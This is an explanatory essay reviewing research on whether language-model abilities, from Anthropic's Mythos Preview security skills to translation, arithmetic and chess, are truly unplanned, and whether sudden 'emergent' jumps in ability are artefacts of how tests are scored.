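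The evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners and offered them up to $100 million in credits to search their software with it, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

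Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. This helps a lot in practice, because people have to check whatever the model reports. Mythos 5, a successor that Anthropic released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

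The jump in security ability may be partly the result of a broader improvement in general ability, as Carlini and colleagues claim. Anthropic tracks its models' general ability with an index of many benchmarks, and progress on that index sped up by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3 in the period leading to Mythos Preview, depending on where one starts counting. The company credits the faster progress to specific advances by its human researchers, but says the details are too sensitive to publish.

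### Who failed to plan it

In October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described the security skills of the company's models as "emergent abilities", by-products of building generally useful assistants. Anthropic then took an approach similar to OpenAI's with Codex, assigning researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It says it deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

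This work seems to have continued. Anthropic's undated job advertisement *Research Engineer*, online by January 2026, was for people to build reinforcement learning tasks in secure coding, fixing vulnerabilities and other kinds of defence, and to put the results into production training runs. The advertisement shows that defensive security was a training target at Anthropic before Mythos Preview came out, but not whether the model received any of that training.

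"Unplanned" fits Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws better than its skill at finding them, but even for exploits the label is uncertain, because the two skills are hard to separate. Trying to exploit a suspected flaw is a good way to confirm that it is real, so a model that learns to find and fix flaws may well learn something about exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues say much the same when they note that the improvements that helped the model patch vulnerabilities also helped it exploit them. They say they did not "explicitly" train for these skills, which does not rule out this kind of indirect training.

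GPT-2 learned to translate only by predicting text, and its developers had removed almost all the French, whereas Mythos Preview also went through substantial post-training. According to the job advertisement, Anthropic's reinforcement learning team had a significant effect on its models' autonomy, coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues attribute the security skills to improvements in the same three areas. A model that has practiced writing, running and debugging programs extensively has learned most of what it needs to break them. Anthropic had been testing its models for such skills for years, so it can hardly have been surprised that a model that was better at programming was also better at hacking, though the size of the improvement may have surprised it.

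The evidence about the developers' plans is also weaker. Radford and colleagues counted the French in their training text, and Brown and colleagues listed their sources and searched their training text for the sums. Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Nothing public contradicts its account, but outsiders cannot check it. Only Anthropic could run the same security tasks on the base model to see how much of the skill came from predicting text.

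## How predicting text teaches skills that were not targeted

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on every token in the text, and some of those tokens are the answers to sums. Suppose a web page contains "48 plus 76 is 124", and each number is one token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below 1,000 gives 124 a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. If it narrows the range to 114 through 134, the loss falls to 3.04. Limiting that range to even numbers lowers the loss to 2.40, and limiting it to numbers that end in 4 lowers it to 1.10. A model that can add gets the loss close to zero.

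Training favours skills that improve prediction, even when nobody chose them as targets, and it favours partial versions of those skills too. Memorising the answer works as well as calculating it for arithmetic problems that appear often, such as 7 times 8. But most problems with larger numbers are rare, so a method that works on new problems does better than a list of old answers. Similarly, when a page gives a French sentence followed by its English version, a model that can translate will predict the English better than one that can only write good English.

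Radford and colleagues relied on this argument when they trained GPT-2. It explains why a skill could appear, but not whether it will. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, learning to add perfectly lowers the average loss by no more than about 0.000007, and in a small model, using the same parameters for grammar will usually reduce the loss more. The argument also doesn't show how much of a skill comes from examples of it and how much from the rest of the text.

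### Examples nobody added on purpose

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, could translate even though its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text for translations that had been included by accident. They used software to label the language of each word, then looked for sentences that closely matched a nearby sentence in another language. About 1.4 percent of the passages mixed English with another language, and 0.34 percent contained at least one translated sentence. They found more than 30 million translated pairs, covering all 44 languages they checked. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed translated phrases shorter than a sentence and pairs that didn't involve English.

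These accidental translations were good training data. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard dataset.

To see how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM and removed more and more of the foreign-language text, replacing it each time so that the total stayed the same. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt:

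| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All mixed-language text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up 0.5 percent of the training data. Without them, the smaller model lost more than half its score, while the larger model lost less than two points. The larger model could still translate after the researchers had removed all the foreign text they could detect, though only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text had slipped past the filter, as had happened with GPT-2, and similar spellings probably helped too. The larger model needed far fewer examples because it made more use of weak clues.

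A language model's accuracy at arithmetic also seems to depend on how often the numbers appear in its training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in GPT-J's public training text. They compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth, which still appeared millions of times. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was common than when it was rare. For addition, it got 88.2 percent right, with a gap of 16.8 points.

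This would be surprising if the model had simply learned to multiply. But Razeghi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim, and ease is an obvious confounder, since numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply. Ease can't explain everything, because multiplying by 24 isn't much easier than multiplying by 23, yet GPT-J did more than 20 points better with 24, the more common number. Common numbers may help because the training text contains more arithmetic with them, or because the model has learned more about the numbers. Converting decades to years was an exception. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J got almost every conversion right, however rare the number, perhaps because it only had to add a zero.

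### Chess models that never learned to answer check

Withholding a skill's own examples from training is a better way to find out how much the skill depends on them. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this for several skills, most thoroughly in chess. They trained models on records of real games, with each move as one token. In about 7 percent of positions, the player to move is in check, meaning the king is under attack. The player must then move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the attack. The models are not given the rules, so they must learn how to respond to check from the games.

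In the main experiments, Marosi and Antal left every move in the text but excluded replies to check from the training loss. The model could read those replies as part of the game but was never trained to predict them. The researchers compared this "withheld" model with an ordinary one that had the same background loss, which is the loss on all other moves. Without this matching, a model that was better at chess in general might have looked like one that understood check.

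A withheld model with 64 million parameters learned which replies to check were good without learning that it had to get out of check. When the king was in check, it put 48 percent of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2 percent for the ordinary model. Yet its most probable legal reply matched the human's move in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model and 30 percent by chance.

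That model's training data still included many replies to check, so Marosi and Antal trained others only on games without any checks. At the first check, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for ordinary models. A harder test paired positions so that, of the same two moves, one was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the position would never rank the legal move higher in both. The smallest model trained without checks did so for 65 percent of pairs and the largest for 78 percent, compared with 93 to 97 percent for ordinary models.

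These models had learned a good deal about answering check without seeing any examples, but they had gaps. When the researchers gave one model 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked, its probability of a legal move rose from 57 to 90 percent in new knight checks but fell from 39 to 35 percent in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The model had learned something closer to a set of separate habits than to the general chess rule for answering check.

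### A formula for what the rest of the text contributes

Marosi and Antal also trained models on some of the replies to check but not others. Let f be the share they kept, from 0 for a withheld model to 1 for an ordinary one. Their formula uses odds, the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. It assumes that a model's odds in a given position are a weighted average of the odds from the ordinary and withheld models:

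odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

They then define t, the support from the rest of the text, so that the withheld model's odds are t/(1 + t) times the ordinary model's. Dividing the equation by odds(1) and taking the logarithm gives the shift in log odds caused by withholding some of the examples:

shift = ln((f + t)/(1 + t))

Early in training, when the background loss was about 2.8, t was about 0.15. A model that kept a tenth of the examples should then have a shift of ln(0.25/1.15), or about −1.53. Where the ordinary model's odds were 19 to 1 (a probability of 95 percent), this model's should be about 4.1 to 1 (81 percent). When the background loss had fallen to 1.85, t was about 0.015. The shift should then be ln(0.115/1.015), or about −2.18, and the same 19 to 1 odds should fall to about 2.2 to 1 (68 percent).

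The gap widens as models improve. Over this period, the withheld models' overall odds of a legal reply grew by half, while the ordinary models' grew fivefold.

The formula fits chess very well. With a value of t taken only from ordinary and withheld models, it predicted the results of 15 partly trained models with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds. It was much less accurate for most of the other skills the researchers tested, which included closing brackets, predicting forced passes in Othello and writing molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES. For these it was off by between 0.26 and 1.7 unless the researchers fitted its parameters to each skill.

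Much of the support in chess came from a closely related rule, that a player who isn't in check still can't make a move that exposes the king to attack. Also withholding positions involving this rule reduced t by 63 percent, while withholding similar shares of positions at random reduced it by 19 or 33 percent.

### Giving the examples back

The withheld models scored badly on replies to check but learned them very quickly once Marosi and Antal let those examples count in training again. From the latest checkpoints, the models needed less than 1 percent of the training data a new model needed to reach the same level. The figure was 3 to 7.5 percent counting a short warm-up that contained no replies to check.

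To test whether trained models simply learn everything faster, the researchers made a control rule by scrambling the labels of the correct replies in a fixed way. The scrambled rule made no sense as chess, but new models took almost exactly as much time to learn it as the real one, so it was equally difficult. The withheld models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. For the smallest model's latest checkpoint, the ratio was 11 to 13, and that model learned even the scrambled rule at least roughly ten times faster than a new model. General progress had helped it learn an arbitrary rule, but it had also learned something about the real one.

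Test scores barely predicted this. Among models scoring near the bottom, the current score predicted which of two would learn faster only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. How well an ordinary model with the same background loss performed the skill was a better predictor, correct 85 percent of the time. Once the ordinary model was past the target level, each additional unit of log odds cut the data needed by a factor of about ten in chess and web text, and four in SMILES. One SMILES model gave the digit that closes a ring of atoms a probability of only 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two training steps on the missing examples.

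The largest tests used web-text models with 7 billion parameters. In one, the researchers excluded the names of capital cities from the loss wherever they followed the name of the country. They did this in two training runs with different seeds, then reintroduced the examples at six checkpoints in each. From the last checkpoint, the models reached the target with 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the data needed from scratch. From the three earliest, neither reached it in the time allowed. The researchers also tried a scrambled list of capitals in one of the runs. It took 12 times as much data as the true list from the last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as much from scratch. However, the models had already seen countries paired with their capitals before the examples were reintroduced. Sentences such as "the capital of France is Paris" were still in the text they read, and phrases such as "Paris, France"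 still counted towards the loss because the city comes first.

The other large test filtered whole documents, as a developer might to keep a dangerous ability out of a model. Marosi and Antal cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3 percent of their usual share. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. After they restored the documents, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1 percent of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It learned to write working Rust more slowly. At first, 18 percent of its programs compiled, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13 percent of its total, 37 percent compiled, compared with 41 percent for the unfiltered model.

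The 2.1 percent somewhat understates how much Rust the filtered model used, since it had already been trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust. Counting those, it had used 28 percent as much Rust as the unfiltered model at the same accuracy. The result also comes from a single training run, but smaller models trained with no documents labelled as Rust, Chinese or astronomy gave similar results. Eleven of the twelve closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5 percent of the usual data on the subject.

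### What models learn inside when they learn to add

Researchers have also looked inside language models to see what the models learned from predicting text. They have studied addition most closely, often in Llama, Meta's family of open models.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates that list in a series of layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the list for a number *a* as a combination of *a* and pairs of waves, cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. Each pair works like a dial with T marks. On the ten-mark dial, 8, 48 and 128 all fall on mark 8, so the mark gives the last digit. The two-mark dial shows whether the number is odd or even.

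Dials are useful for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 48 + 76, the ten-mark dial turns 288 degrees for the 8 and 216 for the 6. The total is 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is mark 4, so the answer ends in 4. The 100-mark dial gives the last two digits, 24, and a rough estimate of the answer's size is then enough to identify it as 124.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar process. Some parts of the network mainly estimated the size of the answer, while others mainly worked out its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The model's best guess began as an approximation and became exact in later layers. These kinds of partial knowledge lower the loss on "124" step by step, so it isn't surprising that training finds them.

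*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less flattering account, in which models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", made up of many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as favouring answers between 4 and 6. The two accounts may describe much the same thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in a Llama model that track the answer's last digit, its tens digit, or whether it is even. Each property fits many possible answers, but *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that the combination identifies a single answer.

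Models reuse this machinery for other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting round the circle in which it represents the months. Just 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

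The evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers copied part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total in over 60 percent of cases, sometimes with an extra 100 added. This worked even for questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where it had often computed the correct total, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

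*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar overlap between sums written as symbols, computer code and word problems. In three Llama models, the circuit shared by all three forms was necessary and sufficient for the arithmetic. If a model uses the same neurons for different kinds of problem, training on one kind can improve its performance on the others, so a page about train timetables could help it a little with algebra homework.

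Models can learn some of the machinery for arithmetic without seeing sums. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on original and altered versions of the same web text. They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the model's internal representation of that number, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model trained on the original text scored 85. Swapping numbers between passages lowered the score to 29, and replacing each number with a random one, while keeping common numbers common, lowered it to 0. Another model was trained on passages that each contained at most one number written in digits. It cannot have seen a sum in digits, yet it scored 45 for the last digit and 86 for whether the number was odd or even.

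Adding takes much more than knowing a number's last digit. But when Fu and colleagues then trained the models on long addition, the one already trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers.

They also warn against reading too much into the dials. Repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text. An older type of network had a strong pattern with a period of 10, but the classifier couldn't read the last digit from it at all. The transplants are better evidence because they change the model's answer.

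### Features that seem useless for the next token

A model trained to predict the next token can learn things that don't help it predict that token. OthelloGPT, a network trained on legal Othello moves, keeps track of squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) give two reasons for this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

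Next-token prediction can train a model to track information it doesn't need for the next token, for two reasons. The first is that a model can use what it computed for earlier tokens. If storing what is on a square of a game board now will help predict a move ten turns later, the loss on that later move will train the model to store it. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. The second is that a model uses the same parameters for every token. If tracking a square helps at one point in a game, the model will tend to track it at other points too, whether or not that helps there. They call this circuit sharing.

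They measured how much each route contributed as OthelloGPT trained. For squares that didn't matter to the next move, the loss on that move had no detectable effect, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. The model tracked these squares less accurately than the ones that mattered, which fits this explanation.

Pre-caching was also important for language. The researchers trained small models on children's stories and blocked the loss on later tokens from affecting earlier computations. This raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, cutting the probability typically given to the right token from about 8 percent to under 4 percent. The models still learned parts of speech and basic grammar about as well as before, so they probably lost more complex abilities. In Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, features with an unusually large effect on later tokens were often related to code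 or other formal text.

A model's ability to predict several tokens ahead doesn't mean that it plans ahead. In Gemma 2, the features most attributable to pre-caching were less useful than other features for predicting the next few tokens. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models can predict ahead mainly because neighbouring tokens depend on similar features.

Models can also learn part of a skill that the text never demonstrates. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether small models could identify who did what to whom in a sentence. Wikipedia articles don't label these roles, but knowing them helps to predict what comes next. Four models were trained on Wikipedia, and their main layers were then frozen. Only a simple component for identifying the roles and the lists of numbers that initially represent each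 token were trained on the task. These models scored 36 to 45 out of 100, while models given the same task training without the Wikipedia training scored 24 to 26. Training all the parameters on the task raised the scores to between 45 and 66. Prediction alone had taught the models some of the skill, but in the larger ones, more than half of the improvement over the models without Wikipedia training came from training all the parameters on the task.

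### How often "unplanned" means "untaught"

For most of the famous unplanned abilities, the training text contained examples of the task. PaLM's training text contained millions of translations, GPT-2's contained a few, and GPT-3's contained at least some sums. Nobody had included these examples to teach the tasks, but the models learned from them. Berti and colleagues warn that an impressive ability may just reflect sophisticated interpolation of the training data, which seems at least partly true of GPT-J's multiplication.

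The chess models trained on games without checks are the best counterexample. They don't quite meet Rogers and Luccioni's standard of having nothing relevant in the training text, because the games were full of players keeping their kings safe. But the text had no examples of the skill itself, and the models still learned much of it. "Untaught" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the model as well as the text. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM could do without translations in its training text that the 1-billion-parameter version badly needed.

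It would be useful to know where Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws falls on this scale. Its training text probably described most of the methods it used, but it is much harder to guess how well it would have done without those descriptions. Marosi and Antal tested fairly narrow skills in models far smaller than today's best, and how much the rest of the text helped varied a lot between skills.

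It still matters whether a model was ever taught a skill. Marosi and Antal made chess models that had learned to respond to check lose the ability, either by training them further without examples of it or by training against it. They compared these with models that had never had the examples. Both groups started from equally poor scores, but the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the same level.

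## Whether sudden jumps come from the way ability is scored

A model can learn part of a skill. The chess models, for example, learned which replies to check were good but not that they had to get out of check. If a test gives no credit for partial skill, scores can stay near zero while the model improves, then climb steeply once it starts getting whole answers right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the reported sudden jumps in ability. Their case is good for arithmetic and weaker for multiple-choice tests. Even where they are right, their argument is less useful for predicting new jumps than for explaining past ones.

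### The jumps researchers had reported

Most of the examples came from the 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues, who collected test results from earlier papers, mainly on GPT-3 and four families of models from Google and DeepMind. For each test, they plotted every model's score against its training compute. They looked for scores that stayed near chance and then rose steeply, and for techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, that helped only above a certain scale. These are some of the thresholds they listed:

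| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
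| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to law. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Nobody foresaw the jump on Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

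The thresholds are rough, partly because there were few large models to test. In the MMLU comparison, the second-largest Gopher and Chinchilla models had 7 billion parameters and scored about 25 percent, no better than guessing. The largest had 280 billion and 70 billion respectively, so the graph would not show any gradual rise between 7 billion parameters and those sizes.

Many more examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Two members of Wei's team went through the tasks by hand and labelled the ones with jumps. Here too the threshold depended on the model. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters did not.

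BIG-Bench's creators measured sudden improvement with a formula they called breakthroughness, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reproduces:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next largest. The result is negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5. Four models that improved in equal steps would get 3. The formula is very sensitive to how flat the low scores are. If the middle two models had scored 6 and 7 percent, the median step would have been 1 and the breakthroughness 85.

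### From smooth loss to a sudden rise

Schaeffer and colleagues start from scaling laws. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. Then p, the probability the model gives to the correct token, rises smoothly too:

p = e^(−loss)

Suppose the answer is five tokens long and the tester scores it by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. A tester who counted incorrect tokens instead would find 5 × (1 − p) on average.

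| p | Loss per token | Chance that all five tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, but its exact match score rises by only 3 points. When p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, it again makes one fewer mistake, and its score rises by 42 points.

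A short test can hide the early progress completely. With p at 0.3, a model would average 0.24 correct answers on a test of 100 questions and have a 78 percent chance of getting none right. The tester would need about 1,200 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one correct answer. Some real tests were much shorter. A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, had only 32 questions.

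Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute apparent jumps to scores that distort the rate of errors per token, tests with too few questions, and comparisons that include too few large models.

Other researchers had already suspected that scoring might explain some of the jumps. BIG-Bench's creators noticed that some jumps disappeared under measures that gave partial credit, and Wei and colleagues warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues turned this suspicion into testable predictions.

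### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

Researchers asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply 2-digit numbers and add 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When only exact matches counted as correct, scores on problems with 4- or 5-digit answers jumped as the models grew. The researchers then measured the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer. This distance fell steadily as the models grew.

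They also wrote more test problems, and on the longer test every model scored above chance, even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is their best evidence, because it shows that the small models did occasionally succeed and that earlier tests were too short to catch it.

Their evidence that the improvement was smooth is weaker. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next one down. Nobody can tell from these models whether performance rose gradually or suddenly in between. Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic accuracy scale on the graph of the longer test. A rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same height on that scale as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a large jump can look like steady progress.

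Edit distance is also a strange way to grade arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it is only one edit away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. Koyejo defended partial credit to Quanta Magazine by describing tests of how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. These tests are a reasonable way to detect partial skill, but they don't measure how close the answer is to the correct number.

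The formula also leaves a puzzle about how fast GPT-3 improved. Berti and colleagues quote scores on 3-digit addition of 1 percent for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. If the score is p raised to the number of tokens in the answer, its logarithm is proportional to the loss. The loss on the answers must then have fallen by a factor of ln(0.01)/ln(0.80), or about 21, between the smallest and largest models, however many tokens the answers had. Over the same range, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law gives a fall of only 23 percent in the loss on ordinary text.

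That calculation is rough, because it treats all sums as equally hard and assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. But the gap is enormous. Scoring by exact match helps explain why researchers missed the early improvement, but not why the models improved so much faster at sums than at predicting text. Similarly, Wei and colleagues point out that grading only the final answer to a problem with several steps can hide progress on the steps, but can't explain why the model starts to get the steps right.

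### BIG-Bench and the vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most of the other models with reported jumps, so they reanalysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real jump should appear under any sensible measure of the task. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures showed possible jumps according to the breakthroughness formula. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under only four measures, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

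The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two measures. If nearly all did, nearly all jumps would appear there whatever the cause. But BIG-Bench often scored a task in several ways, and the lack of jumps under the other measures is some evidence for the argument. Berti and colleagues object that the formula-based count included only cases with a breakthroughness above 100. By that rule, even four models scoring 5, 6, 7 and 90 percent would not show a jump.

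Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps are flukes. By their count, BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations. With so many, a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

The LaMDA family allowed a more direct test because its outputs were available. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. With two options, this score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared, but there were only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, hadn't shown a jump originally.

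For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in models that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for reading a whole set correctly. A network that reads 90 percent of characters correctly would get ten in a row right about 35 percent of the time, while one that reads 99 percent correctly would do so about 90 percent of the time.

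These experiments prove that a scoring method can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but they can't show how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

### When questions differ in difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their independence assumption is false. This hardly matters for a single question, because a model's probability for each token already depends on the earlier tokens, and multiplying those probabilities gives its exact chance of producing the whole answer. The assumption becomes a problem when someone averages over many questions.

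Exact-match scores jump most steeply when the questions are about equally hard. Suppose a model's average p is 0.7 on a test with five-token answers. If p is 0.7 for every question, the model gets 17 percent of the answers right. If p is 0.99 for half the questions and 0.41 for the other half, it gets 48 percent right. When difficulty varies, growing models get the easy questions right first and the hard ones later, so the score rises more gradually. Random sums with a fixed number of digits are about equally hard, but most exams mix easier and harder questions.

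Partial credit doesn't always remove the distortion. Wei and colleagues scored three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers under every measure available, including the translation score BLEU. They found jumps under all of them and concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain the jumps. But BLEU gives credit for runs of up to four correct words, and if a model gets each word right with probability p, it gets a run of four right with probability p⁴. Even a perfect three-word sentence can score zero because it contains no four-word run. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that a small increase in errors per token can make BLEU fall sharply, so jumps in BLEU are poor evidence against their view that jumps come from the scoring.

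The loss is better evidence because it has no such threshold. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, including unscrambling words, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss improved even while its other scores were near zero, which supports the idea of hidden progress. The loss also began to improve faster at about the model size where the other scores jumped. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei later singled out the task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where this change was large and would have been hard to predict.

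He also pointed to tasks on which models get worse over several sizes before suddenly improving. The p⁵ formula can't account for these, because p⁵ rises whenever p does. Something about the models' answers must have got worse and then better.

### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions to scoring that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option highest. With two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, and a model that gives it 0.51 gets full credit. Small improvements can't compound over many tokens on these questions because the answers are short.

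This makes the score on one question jump, but a test score is an average over many questions. If models crossed the halfway point on different questions at different sizes, the average would rise gradually. The test score would jump only if models crossed that point on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring method doesn't explain why they would.

The kinds of task that showed jumps also count slightly against the argument. If long answers and exact-match scoring were the main cause, jumps should have been common in arithmetic. But Wei and colleagues were surprised to find them in a relatively low share of BIG-Bench's arithmetic and maths tasks. Analogies, word meanings and social reasoning had some of the highest shares. However, many tasks with several steps were still at chance for every model, as one would expect on Schaeffer and colleagues' account if p had not yet risen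 far enough.

Smooth measures can also mislead, because a model's loss can improve without the model getting better at the task. For example, two models could both be guessing on a test with two options per question. One is overconfident and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half. The other always gives it 0.5. The first has an average loss of 2.31 and a Brier score of 0.49, while the second has a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. A series of models that gradually became less overconfident would improve smoothly on both measures while learning nothing about the questions.

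Something like this seems to have happened with LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which reduced the loss on the wrong options as well as the right ones. The two losses separated only at a certain size, and accuracy rose there. For those tasks, the smooth fall in loss is weak evidence that the smaller models were gradually learning to choose correctly.

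MMLU has been studied most thoroughly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They still saw a sharp improvement when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, contrary to what the work of Schaeffer and colleagues suggests.

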